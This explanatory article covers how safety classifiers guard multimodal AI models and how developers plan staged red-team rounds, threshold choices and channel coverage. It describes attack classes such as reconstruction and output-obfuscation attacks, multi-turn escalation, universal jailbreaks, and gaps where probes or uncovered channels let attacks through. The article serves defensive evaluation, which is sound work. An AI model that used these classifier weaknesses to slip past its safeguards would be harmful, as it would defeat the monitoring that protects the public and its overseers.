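# Red-teaming AI safety classifiers in stages and reporting the risk that remains

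## How safety classifiers guard a multimodal model

A safety classifier is a detector that runs alongside an AI model and scores its inputs or outputs. If the score passes a threshold, the system blocks the exchange. Classifiers are separate from the model's own refusals, which come from training it to decline harmful requests. Developers use both because people keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or packaging a request so that a trained model answers what it would normally decline. Much of the published work concerns severe misuse, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, though image and video generators also use classifiers for sexual, violent and political content.

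Developers test such a system by red-teaming it, which means having people or automated tools attack it to find weaknesses before a hostile user does. Repairs do not fix every weakness, and the risk left after a developer has applied all its risk-reduction measures is called residual risk. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use despite this risk.

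### One request from start to finish

When a user uploads a photograph to a chat assistant and types a question about it, an input classifier scores both, and often other inputs too, before the model answers. On Anthropic's models Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, the classifiers cover everything the model reads, including saved memory, web search results and files, according to the company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. A passage in an attached document can therefore cause a block even if the user typed nothing objectionable.

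Image generators need a check that considers text and images together, because a harmless photograph and a harmless-sounding instruction can produce a harmful edit. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety report on the image generator in ChatGPT, describes a language model that checks each request against policy before the image system receives it. A second, multimodal monitor then examines the text and the input images, and the system analyses them together to catch malicious edits.

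The model may still refuse an input that the classifier lets through, and from outside this looks much like a block by the classifier. Anthropic's API returns the stop reason "refusal" in both cases, and Anthropic points developers to a second field that names the classifier responsible. Testers need to log that field because a refusal by the model is not evidence that the classifier works.

If the model does answer, an output classifier scores the answer while the model is still writing it, because the user reads the text as it appears. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained a classifier that estimates after every token (a fragment of about a word) whether the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as the estimate passes the threshold. Pictures are easier because the system can check a finished picture before showing it,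 but live speech allows no such delay. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the safeguards for a voice model that listens and talks at the same time can interrupt the response, play a spoken safety message and, in higher-risk cases, end the call.

When the cybersecurity classifiers block a request to Opus 5, Anthropic by default reruns it on Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model with its own safeguards, so the user may still get a response.

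For biological risks, OpenAI also reviews image conversations after the fact, using reasoning models and human reviewers, and suspends some accounts that show a pattern of misuse. The earlier checks can also vary by account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards for the company's model Astra, reports a stricter refusal boundary for accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk. Two testers who send the same request from different accounts may therefore get different results, so a test report has to state which kind of account the testers used.

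### Input, output and exchange classifiers

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic built their classifiers by fine-tuning language models on synthetic examples. They wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a helpful-only model (a version of the model without safety training) generate requests and answers to match. The helpful-only model is also used to measure harm, because its answer to a dangerous question shows how much detail a successful jailbreak could extract.

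Each training answer for the output classifier has a single label, harmful or harmless, for the whole text. The classifier learns to estimate $p(y=1 \mid t_1 \ldots t_k)$, the probability that the whole answer is harmful given only its first $k$ tokens, and the training penalises errors at every $k$. In use, the system stops an answer as soon as the estimate at any token exceeds a threshold. It does not resume a stopped answer, so the outcome depends on the highest estimate so far.

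An input classifier and an output-only classifier each receive only one side of the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same company, describes two classes of attack that exploit this limitation. Reconstruction attacks scatter pieces of a harmful request through harmless material, so the input looks innocent until the model reassembles the request. Output obfuscation attacks get the model to disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that the answer makes no sense without the input.

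Their remedy was the exchange classifier. It scores the prompt first, then scores the prompt and answer together as the model writes the answer. In human testing it was more robust than the older pair of classifiers, but it took about 50% more compute to run.

### Probes and cascades

All of these classifiers are language models in their own right, and running a second model over all traffic is expensive. A probe avoids most of the expense. As the guarded model processes text, it computes activations, long lists of numbers that represent the text inside the model. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

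$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

Here $x$ stands for the activations at the current token, $w$ and $b$ for the learned weights and offset, and $\sigma$ for a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model already computes $x$, so the probe adds little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, roughly 20,000 times fewer than the 8 billion or so that a small separate classifier takes. They also average the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens, so that a single high score does not block a harmless answer.

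In the Google DeepMind study *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that existing probe designs trained on short prompts generalised badly to long ones. The simplest design missed nearly every attack in very long prompts.

In a cascade, a classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that needs more. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. Their system allows prompts that score below the lower one, blocks those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. Cunningham and colleagues use a single threshold for escalation. Exchanges that a probe scores above it go to a second classifier, and the final score is a weighted mix, 0.55 of the probe's raw score and 0.45 of the second classifier's. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe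 escalated about 5.5% of exchanges.

The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because each one uses extra computing time but doesn't deny a user an answer. Misses are more serious because the second classifier never receives what the probe lets through, so an attacker only has to defeat the probe to get past the whole cascade.

### What a threshold costs

Someone has to choose the score at which the system blocks a request. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also turns away more legitimate users. Because attacks are rare, wrongly blocked requests can far outnumber the attacks caught. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest. Each day it would block 95 harmful requests and about 1,000 legitimate ones.

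| Invented figures, one day | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Legitimate requests | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| All requests | 1,095 | 998,905 | 1,000,000 |

Even at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the classifier blocks about a thousand legitimate requests every day, more than ten for each attack it catches. If the developer lowers the threshold until the classifier catches 99 of the 100 attacks, and the false-positive rate rises to 1%, the classifier blocks four more attacks but also about 9,000 more legitimate requests every day.

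Developers seldom know which live requests were harmful, so they often report a flag rate, the share of all traffic that the classifiers block. In the table it is 0.11%, very close to the false-positive rate, because harmful requests are rare. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flags 0.05% of production traffic, or 500 requests per million. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes the same figure as a refusal rate on harmless queries. The two rates are close on ordinary traffic but would be far apart on traffic full of attacks.

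Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by minimising a weighted sum of errors, with a weight of 50 for blocking ordinary prompts, 5 for missing attacks, and 2 for blocking legitimate security questions that resemble attacks. Sharma and colleagues also prioritised ordinary users, setting limits on false positives and then choosing the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits.

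Anthropic judged that its model Fable 5 could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), when the company released the model, it blocked almost all biology questions as a safety margin, including many it knew to be harmless. It later rewrote the constitution and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Changing a threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, while retraining can reduce both. But tests of the old classifier don't establish how the retrained one behaves.

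### Channels

A multimodal system has several channels: typed text, images, audio, video, uploaded files and the media the system generates. A classifier can act only on the channels it receives. A text classifier cannot check a written question in a photograph unless another component extracts the words first.

Developers can cover the channels by converting them into something an existing classifier accepts. For its video generator Sora 2, OpenAI runs safety models on the prompt, frames of the output video and transcripts of the audio. This conversion loses information. Single frames omit the motion between them, and a transcript omits the speaker's voice, so a classifier that receives only the transcript cannot detect that the speaker sounds like a child, which is one of the things OpenAI's red-teamers examined in GPT-Live.

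Other developers build classifiers that take the media directly. *OmniGuard* (2025) presents a family of guard models that accept text, images, video and audio in any combination and return a verdict, the policy categories violated and a written explanation. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes Meta's Llama Guard 4 as a multimodal classifier pruned from a larger multimodal model.

A probe trained only on text may miss harm in a picture that it would catch in text, even though it reads the guarded model's activations, which reflect all of the model's input. The probes in the Google DeepMind study had trouble even with text that was just longer than their training examples.

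### Why a reusable method matters more than a single lapse

No classifier catches everything, so testers need to know which failures matter most. For weapons, the main worry is the universal jailbreak, one reusable method that gets detailed harmful answers to most requests in a domain. A harmful technical project has many steps, and Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one and so needs reliable, specific help with the great majority of them.

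They illustrate the point with a process of $N$ steps, in which the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. The 60% comes from their most successful tester. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps of a ten-step process is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. They are right to offer the model only as an illustration, because real attackers can retry a failed step or look the answer up elsewhere. With a universal jailbreak, the steps are no longer independent, because a method that worked on the first step will probably work on later steps.

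This reasoning does not apply to harms such as sexual deepfakes, where a single image injures its victim without any further steps. For such content, the relevant measure is the rate of individual failures, which OpenAI reports for its image generator. Among prompts written to provoke a violation, about 1.1% on one of its two models and 1.4% on the other produced an unsafe image that would have reached the user.

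### Layers, and whether they fail together

Every mechanism lets some harmful content through, so developers layer several of them. Sharma and colleagues use the "swiss-cheese" model of accidents, in which each layer of defence has holes and a hazard gets through only where the holes line up.

The benefit of stacking safeguards depends on how often they miss the same attacks. If refusal training, an input classifier and an output classifier each miss one attack in ten, and the misses are independent, all three fail together on one attack in a thousand. If they all miss the same attacks, the stack still misses one in ten, and the second and third layers add nothing. Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes, and attackers push them towards the higher miss rate by looking for inputs on which every layer fails.

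Some evidence suggests that combining classifiers with different mechanisms helps. When Cunningham and colleagues compared how classifiers ranked the same jailbreak attempts, the probe and an external classifier agreed less than two external classifiers did, although the training data came from the same distribution. Combining the probe with an external classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two external classifiers. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that a cascade of a probe and a second classifier could outperform either one alone, even when the second classifier was weaker than the probe.

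The classifiers are only partly independent. Those trained from the same constitution share its omissions, and if none of them receives audio, they all miss attacks delivered through it. Before multiplying the miss rates of several layers, an evaluator should run the same attacks against each layer alone and count how many get past more than one.

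## Setting the safeguard requirement and planning the rounds

Counting the attacks that get past each layer is useful only if someone has decided which attacks matter and how many may get through. Suppose testers spend a month on a chat assistant and find four ways to make it explain a dangerous laboratory procedure. Whether the safeguards failed depends on whom the developer meant to stop, how much effort that person could put in and how detailed the explanations were. A developer who answers these questions after reading the results will be tempted to answer them in the product's favour.

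The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models before and after release, has published a procedure that begins with these decisions.

### The five principles and their template

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* gives five steps for evaluating misuse safeguards, the technical measures that stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. It does not cover measures against theft of the model.

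The developer begins by stating safeguard requirements. It can take a rule from its usage policy, such as a ban on using the model for malicious cyberattacks, and turn it into a claim that the safeguards must prevent users from doing so. Unlike the rule, this claim can fail a test. UK AISI also recommends that the developer name the attackers it has in mind and any assumptions it makes.

The next step is a safeguards plan, which describes everything the developer intends to deploy. UK AISI divides these safeguards into system safeguards, which stop people with access to the system from getting harmful behaviour out of it; access safeguards, which stop people who would misuse the system from gaining access; and maintenance safeguards, which keep the other two working over time. Safety classifiers are system safeguards, identity checks would be access safeguards, and a standing process for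 retraining a classifier when a new jailbreak appears would be a maintenance safeguard. Some of these details are commercially sensitive, and UK AISI accepts that a developer need not share all of them with everyone involved.

In the third step, the developer documents evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. The evidence can include red-teaming of the whole stack or of single components, tests on existing datasets, and automated attacks. UK AISI wants third parties either to gather the evidence or to assess the developer's.

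A plan can list kinds of evidence without saying how much would be enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that scores developers' published safety policies, gave one developer 50% on this point. The developer had listed only "potential" assessments of its safeguards, and the reviewers wanted it to describe what evidence would be enough to meet its own threshold. Their comment was about safeguards against misaligned models, but a classifier plan that promises "extensive red-teaming" without a pass mark has the same defect.

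The fourth step produces a plan for regular reassessment, since new jailbreaks can weaken a system that was adequate at launch. The plan needs to list events that trigger a reassessment as well as scheduled dates. In earlier guidance on when to test, UK AISI pointed to outside developments such as new agent frameworks (software that lets a model carry out long tasks) and newly discovered ways to bypass safeguards.

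Finally, the developer combines the evidence and the reassessment plan into a written justification that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to meet them. UK AISI sees value in having outsiders critique this justification and in publishing a version without the sensitive parts.

UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* comes with a template that turns the principles into concrete questions for the developer to answer. The template, described as lightweight in the abstract, suits a developer that has safeguards but has never written down what they are for. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) gives a full worked argument, following the same steps for a hypothetical assistant. Its top claim is that, with the safeguards in place, the expected large-scale harm from the assistant stays below a threshold $T$. Without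 safeguards, the assistant would give meaningful help to an attacker, so the developer can't argue that the model is too weak to matter and must rely entirely on the safeguards.

The five steps don't specify how strict a developer should be. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, says that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective or how they compare across models. Two developers could follow all five steps carefully and still hold themselves to very different standards. An outside evaluator therefore has to judge the requirement as well as the results.

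### Writing a requirement for one product

*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) argues that testers should work from a particular product's safety specification. It distinguishes the model (the trained network), the product (an application built on it) and the system (the product together with its monitoring, staff, users and surroundings).

Their main reason is that harm depends on use. A model that helps novelists brainstorm might reasonably write scenes that a maths tutor for children should not. A picture of two people kissing can be innocent or malicious depending on facts the picture doesn't show. Tools add risks of their own. An assistant may be right to create and save a sensitive image, and its email tool may have many safe uses, but emailing that image to certain people would be harmful. A test of the model alone would miss this.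 RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, likewise notes that one model can underpin many systems with different risk profiles. The GovAI report recommends that developers judge their safeguards separately for each major deployment configuration, because a model's safeguards may differ across access tiers and platforms.

If each product needs its own requirement, a company that sells one model through an app, a voice service and an API would need at least three, and its results would be hard to compare with other companies'. Wang and colleagues partly answer this objection. They say that the safety considerations should be similar when the product is nearly the same as the model, as with a general-purpose API, and that one jailbreak built on a general principle can threaten many products. That suggests a shared core requirement for severe harms, with separate clauses for each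 product's audience and channels.

I find a different weakness harder to answer, so to speak, from inside their scheme: the company writes the specification.

A company may profit from an AI product that is fun and addictive but unhealthy for some vulnerable users. If that company writes the specification, it could leave out this harm, and testers who followed the specification faithfully would report no violations.

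Here is a sample requirement for an invented assistant. All the figures are invented too.

> The safeguards on the consumer version of the assistant (web and mobile app, free and paid accounts) must prevent a person with undergraduate knowledge of biology, working alone, from getting detailed guidance on most steps of producing a listed biological agent. The developer assumes that this person has six months, $20,000, up to 20 accounts and access to every published jailbreak, but no inside knowledge of the classifiers and no copy of the model's weights. The requirement covers typed text, images, recorded and live speech, video, uploaded files, web pages the assistant opens, and everything the assistant generates, singly or in combination. The safeguards pass if they meet two conditions. First, in the last round before release, 20 outside testers with 100 hours each find no single method that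 gets answers at least half as detailed as the helpful-only model's to more than 5 of 10 reserved questions. Second, the classifiers flag no more than 0.2% of a week's ordinary traffic.

The sentence on resources is the most important part of the requirement. Wang and colleagues list questions that a realistic threat model (a description of the attacker and the attacker's means) must cover, including how many malicious users there are, what computing resources they have, whether they know which model they face, and whether they can query it repeatedly. If the requirement omits the number of accounts, for example, the testers and the developer could later disagree about whether to count an attack spread over 50 accounts.

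The pass criterion only approximates the attacker. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, and the 20 testers work 2,000 hours in total. But none of them works more than 100 hours, so they could all miss a method that takes 400 hours to develop unless they share what they learn. The developer should write down why it considers the approximation good enough.

The requirement limits flagged traffic because otherwise a classifier that blocked every question about biology would pass. A requirement about sexual deepfakes would instead set a maximum rate of individual failures.

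### From GPT-4o's phases to a sequence of rounds

OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o in 2024 is an early example of staged red-teaming on a multimodal model. The *GPT-4o System Card* reports that more than 100 outside testers took part between early March and late June. In the first phase, 10 testers used early versions of the model in single exchanges of text and audio. In the second, 30 testers could hold longer conversations with versions that had early safety measures and also accepted images. In the third, 65 testers attacked improved safety measures on a model that could also produce images. The last phase, again with 65 testers, moved from an internal tool to the voice mode of the iPhone app, with live audio and video.

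The plan widened the channels step by step and ended with a setup close to what customers would use. The model, the safeguards, the channels and the number of testers all changed along the way, so a fall in successful attacks from one phase to the next would not show that the safeguards had improved.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, written after the system cards for GPT-6.2, is about whether models behave as intended rather than about safety classifiers. It divides testing by method into fixed tests, observation of real use, and "auditor" agents that search for failures. When the auditors expose a gap, the company checks the finding and builds a new fixed test from it. A classifier team can copy this process directly.

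A red-team round is a bounded period of adversarial testing against one fixed version of the system, with stated access, rules and success criteria. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing before a decision on release. The sequence below puts cheap tests first so that expensive experts don't spend time on failures a script could have found.

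| Round | Access and knowledge | What stays frozen | When to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test sets | Scripted inputs to the whole system and to each layer | Classifiers, thresholds, test items, grading method | Misses and false positives are within preset limits on every channel |
| Automated attack search | Many queries; classifier scores where possible | The above, plus the search budget | A full budget finds no new class of failure |
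| Internal experts | Design documents, scores, single layers | The whole build; fixes wait for the end of the round | No severe failure remains open, and each fix has survived new variants |
| Paid outside testers | The product as customers get it; a briefing for some | The whole build, the rules and the grading rubric | The system meets the pass criterion in the requirement |
| Government or independent institutes | By agreement; often a helpful-only model for comparison | The release candidate | The developer has answered every serious finding |
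| Shadow deployment | Ordinary users, who do not know of the test | Classifiers and thresholds | The flag rate stays within its limit and reviewers have checked a sample |
| Testing after release | Customer access for outsiders; logs for staff | Each version while testers work on it | Never; set events send the system back to an earlier round |

Developers will find freezing the hardest rule to keep, because a team that discovers a hole wants to close it right away. If the team does so mid-round, the attacks before and after the fix test different systems and no longer belong in one total. Older forms of security testing have the same problem. *SoK* (2026) studies product evaluations under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. It describes mid-evaluation build changes that invalidate weeks of recorded evidence, and vend
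 documents that give a version number but can't tie it to the software the laboratory received. For a classifier stack, the record should therefore identify the exact model, each classifier, each threshold, and any component that converts speech or images into text.

If the hole is dangerous and the system is already public, the developer should close it at once. The round then ends early, and a new one starts on the repaired version.

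The log should also record the testers' effort. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, calls for developers to state which safeguards were active on each version they tested, whether anyone tried to bypass them, and how rigorous the attempts were, such as how long testers spent looking for jailbreaks. Without the time spent, a reader can't tell whether a system resisted 2,000 hours of attack or only an afternoon.

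### Fixed test sets and the limits of single prompts

A fixed test set is a list of harmful and harmless inputs that the developer runs unchanged on every version. It is the easiest way to notice that a new classifier has lost something the old one could do, and it allows comparison across products. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports results for 52 models from 10 major developers. Refusal rates for dangerous biological queries ranged from under 10% to almost 100%, a difference large enough to be informative even if the test is crude. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines four public evaluations with a test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. The index also gives credit for answering harmless requests.

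The false comfort comes from a high score. If a system blocks all $n$ items in a test set, and the items are independent draws from some population of attacks, the highest miss rate $p$ that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

For 300 items, $p$ is about 1%, so a classifier with a perfect score on 300 prompts could still miss one attack in a hundred. That figure applies only to the kinds of attack in the set, and real attackers pick whichever kinds work.

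Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), published on 13 November, makes a broader case against trusting such scores. The company concedes that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests somebody built. It also criticizes testing with single prompts. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company's warning that people extract harmful information by gradual escalation, so a model may handle the first message well and respond inappropriately by the fifth. Business Standard describes one of the company's examples, in which a user preparing a romance scam asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative, and each question could pass on its own.

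Anthropic has one AI model play the user and react to the tested model's answers, so that conversations can develop differently on each run. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point, which is a much stricter standard than an average over answers. If errors were independent, a model that answers appropriately 98% of the time would fail $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18%, of ten-turn conversations. Errors in a real conversation are not independent, since a user who gets one bad answer can build on it, so the true failure rate could be higher or lower.

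Wang and colleagues had reached a similar view a year earlier. They cite evidence that models trained to resist single-message jailbreaks remain highly vulnerable to attacks spread over several messages, and they consider single-message attacks easier to stop with input and output filters. A classifier team's test therefore has to record how much of the conversation each classifier receives, because a classifier that scores only the latest message can't detect an escalation, however well it is trained.

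Anthropic also sets a target for the refusal rate. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on a test that counts refusals but fail people in crisis who need a humane answer and a way to reach human help. In biology and cybersecurity, too, the company thinks a flat refusal is rarely right. It wants the model to help with legitimate requests while withholding operational details.

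That argument applies more directly to models than to classifiers, because a model can write a careful partial answer, whereas a classifier can usually only allow or block. But it also affects how the developer should score the whole system. If the developer only counts blocks, cutting off a supportive answer to someone in distress counts as a success. The developer should therefore include sensitive conversations that the system ought to continue in the test set, and count a block on any of them as an error.

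Anthropic also recommends checking AI graders against human experts. Business Standard gives the example of a grader that rates an answer as safe because it contains a warning, even though the answer also contains the harmful information. Nearly every round uses a grader to determine which attacks succeeded, so a developer should do this check before the first round.

### Automated attack search

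An automated search is meant to cover a wide range of attacks. It generates new ones, observes what happens and adapts. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes a tool called ASTRAL that generates its own test prompts and found substantially more unsafe behaviour than fixed sets of prompts did. The review also cites work in which guardrail performance varied drastically with the style of jailbreak, and another study in which some evasion techniques bypassed widely deployed systems up to 100% of the time.

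Red-teaming usually produces an attack success rate, the share of attempts that work. Srivastava and colleagues warn that a rate measured in one session may not be reproducible, so they suggest averaging over repeated runs. They also say the attacks must suit the application. If a banking chatbot resists prompts about unrelated subjects, that is little evidence that it will resist attacks involving banking.

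A search can stop finding failures because it has exhausted the kinds it is able to find, even if many others remain. For example, a program that rewrites text will never reveal that the system ignores the soundtrack of a video, even with ten times the budget. The exit criterion in the table therefore refers to new classes of failure within a stated budget, and people take over once it is met.

### Testers inside and outside the company

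Internal experts know where the system is likely to be weak. They can read the constitution used to train the classifiers, inspect scores, switch layers off, and go straight to a channel that the designers covered in a hurry. But they also share the designers' assumptions. If everyone involved believes that the speech transcriber catches whispered words, nobody will test whispering. If internal experts find no failures, that shows only that the system withstood the attacks its makers could think of.

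Paid outside testers bring different habits and knowledge. In its comments on draft US guidance, the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, recommended including subject-matter experts so that the scenarios are realistic, and letting testers work in realistic deployment environments (CDT, 2024). Money can attract people who would never apply for a job at the company, as in Anthropic's 2025 bug bounty, but it also leads testers to look for whatever earns the reward. If the rules pay only for a universal jailbreak through the chat window, a lack of reports about uploaded files is not evidence that the safeguards work on them.

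Government and independent institutes come next because their time is scarce and their testers have no employer with a stake in the result. UK AISI has tested the safeguards of a range of systems before and after deployment. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes such work as additional evidence for claims about critical capabilities and safety mitigations. It shouldn't be the only evidence. An institute's name can also give readers false comfort. If a press release says only that an institute tested the model, readers can't tell whether the institute had two days or two months, or whether it saw the final classifiers.

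NPR reports that outside evaluators face a lopsided power dynamic and potential conflicts of interest with the companies they assess. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to conclude much from results beyond the specific settings of the test. An institute can protect itself to some extent by agreeing on access, duration and the right to publish before testing starts, and by including those terms in its report.

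### Testing on live traffic

In a shadow deployment, new classifiers score real traffic but their scores have no effect on users. The developer learns how often the classifiers would have blocked users, and for what content. Invented test prompts are a poor way to estimate this, because real users upload blurred receipts, switch languages mid-sentence and send audio with a television in the background. A week is a sensible minimum, since weekday and weekend traffic differ.

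Shadow deployment also avoids a problem OpenAI raises about observing real use, which is that blocking an exchange limits what the company can learn about how the model would have acted. But if the existing protections stay on during the trial, the new classifiers receive only the traffic those protections let through. The developer then also needs a record of what was blocked, or its estimate will leave out the most suspicious traffic.

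If privacy rules or cost prevent a live trial, a developer can replay stored conversations. OpenAI takes a fixed set of production conversations, with identifying details removed, and has different models continue each one from the same point. This comparison is more controlled than a live trial, but it doesn't show how users would react to the new answers.

A low flag rate is easy to misread because skilled attackers are so rare that a classifier could miss all of them with little effect on the rate. OpenAI similarly notes that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect and that monitors may miss misbehaviour altogether. Shadow results can support the part of the requirement about ordinary users, but they provide almost no evidence for the part that specifies an attacker.

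After release, the public starts testing the safeguards, and bounties can encourage people to report some of what they find to the developer. Monitoring can find misuse that nobody simulated. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's Claude models assess each conversation for safety right after responding. On Claude Fable 5, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. According to the paper, the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified since June 2026, and has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers.

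The percentages measure agreement with another classifier. A harmful conversation that both detectors miss does not lower either figure, so a lack of alerts after release does not rule out misuse that no detector recognises. Earlier methods, for example, had given no sign of some of the misuse that this method found, and finding it is better evidence for the method than the 78%.

### Attacking layers singly and together

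In each round, the developer has to decide whether testers face the whole stack or one layer of it. The pass criterion should refer to the whole stack, because that is what an attacker faces. But the combined result doesn't show which layer stopped the attacks. Wang and colleagues recommend also testing safeguards independently, because a strong one may hide a weakness in another.

Testing the classifier alone can reveal a weakness that a test of the complete system misses. In a hypothetical set of 200 attacks, the complete system stops 196. Tested alone, the model refuses 190 and the classifier blocks only 90, so nearly all of the protection comes from the model's refusals. If the developer then ships a more compliant model that refuses only 120, and the classifier catches 45% of the remaining 80, as it did of the full set, 44 attacks get through instead of 4.

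Testing one layer on its own takes special builds, which outsiders seldom get, so it makes sense for internal experts to do most of that testing and for outside testers to attack the product as a whole. Account bans need a separate test, because a tester who was banned in the first hour could not keep testing the classifiers.

### What to tell the testers

Testers who know how the defence works find weaknesses faster, and their failure to find any is stronger evidence that the defence is sound. Uninformed testers may fail only because they never guessed which component to attack. But a success by someone who has read the design documents may overstate the danger from an outsider who hasn't.

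CDT urged developers to educate red teams about common methods of bypassing safeguards. Those methods are public, so withholding them would only make the testers weaker than the attackers. It is harder to decide whether to share details of the particular system. It is probably best to split the outside testers into two groups of similar skill, describe the classifiers to only one group, and compare how long each takes to bypass them. If the informed group succeeds in ten hours and the other still fails after a hundred, the protection depends heavily on secrecy. The requirement should then list that secrecy as an assumption, and the developer should plan for losing it, since attackers can learn a good deal about a classifier by noting what it blocks.

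### Keeping some attacks out of training

Successful attacks are useful training examples, but a developer who trains on all of them has none left for testing. The retrained classifier will stop the attacks it has learned, so its score will rise even if it is no better at stopping new ones. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warned in its November recommendations that a model may likewise do well because test questions appeared in its training data, and advised using new and varied test data.

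Reserving all of a tester's attacks for evaluation is better than reserving random prompts. One person's attacks tend to resemble each other, so if half of them go into training, the other half are no longer a fair test. Each time the developer adjusts a threshold after looking at the reserved results, the system also becomes a little more closely fitted to them, so after several rounds the developer needs a new group of testers.

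A reserved attack may expose a severe vulnerability in a live product. Leaving users exposed to keep the measurement clean would be indefensible, so the developer should fix the vulnerability, move the attack into the training data, and recruit someone to supply a replacement for the reserve.

### Retesting a fix with new variants

After a developer repairs a classifier in response to a reported jailbreak, rerunning the same attack establishes very little. It will almost certainly fail, but the repaired classifier may have learned only the attack's wording. Wang and colleagues observe that the more difficult single-message attacks seem to be separate, ad hoc problems that developers can patch quickly. A long list of closed reports may therefore reflect many narrow patches.

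A better check uses variants that the repair team has not seen, written by someone who knows the original attack but not the fix. The variants should apply the same idea to other subjects, languages and channels. If the reported attack was typed, some variants should be spoken or placed in a file. Anthropic's paper distinguishes observational tests, which record how a model behaves, from causal tests, which establish whether a particular change altered the behaviour. Retesting a fix is a causal test, so it must run the same variants on both the old and new versions.

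Suppose 30 of 40 variants get past the old classifier and 18 get past the new one. The fix helped, but the attack method still works almost half the time, so the report should stay open. The developer should also run harmless requests that resemble the attack through both versions. If the new classifier blocks many more of these, some of the improvement comes from blocking more requests in general, which the developer could have achieved by lowering the threshold.

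## Testing images, audio, video and files

Retesting a fix with spoken variants, or with variants placed in a file, only makes sense if some classifier receives speech and files. In a multimodal product, even the people who built it may not know whether one does. A coverage table makes this clear by listing which classifiers receive each channel and which of those routes testers have attacked.

### The coverage table

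Each row of the table is a channel, or a combination of channels, through which harm could enter or leave. Each column is a classifier. A cell is marked "tested" if the classifier receives the channel and testers have attacked the classifier's current version through it, "untested" if the classifier receives the channel but testers haven't done this, and "not covered" if the classifier doesn't receive the channel. A combination counts as covered only if one classifier receives all its parts together.

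The table below describes an invented assistant that accepts text, images and speech and returns text and images. Its text input classifier receives typed text, a transcript of any speech, and any words that text-recognition software finds in pictures. The image input classifier scores uploaded pictures one at a time. The exchange classifier receives the same text, all the pictures and the written answer. The image output classifier scores each finished picture on its own.

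| Channel or combination | Text input | Image input | Exchange | Image output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text | Tested | Not covered | Tested | Not covered |
| Picture without writing | Not covered | Tested | Tested | Not covered |
| Writing inside an uploaded picture | Untested | Tested | Untested | Not covered |
| Spoken words | Tested | Not covered | Untested | Not covered |
| Speaker's voice, background sounds | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
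| Typed text with a picture | Not covered | Not covered | Tested | Not covered |
| Speech with a picture | Not covered | Not covered | Untested | Not covered |
| Several pictures together | Not covered | Not covered | Untested | Not covered |
| Written answer | Not covered | Not covered | Tested | Not covered |
| Generated picture | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Tested |
| Writing inside a generated picture | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Untested |
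| Written answer with a generated picture | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The untested cells show what to test in the next round. Two rows have no coverage, and more testing won't change that. For each, the developer has to build coverage, close the channel, or record the gap.

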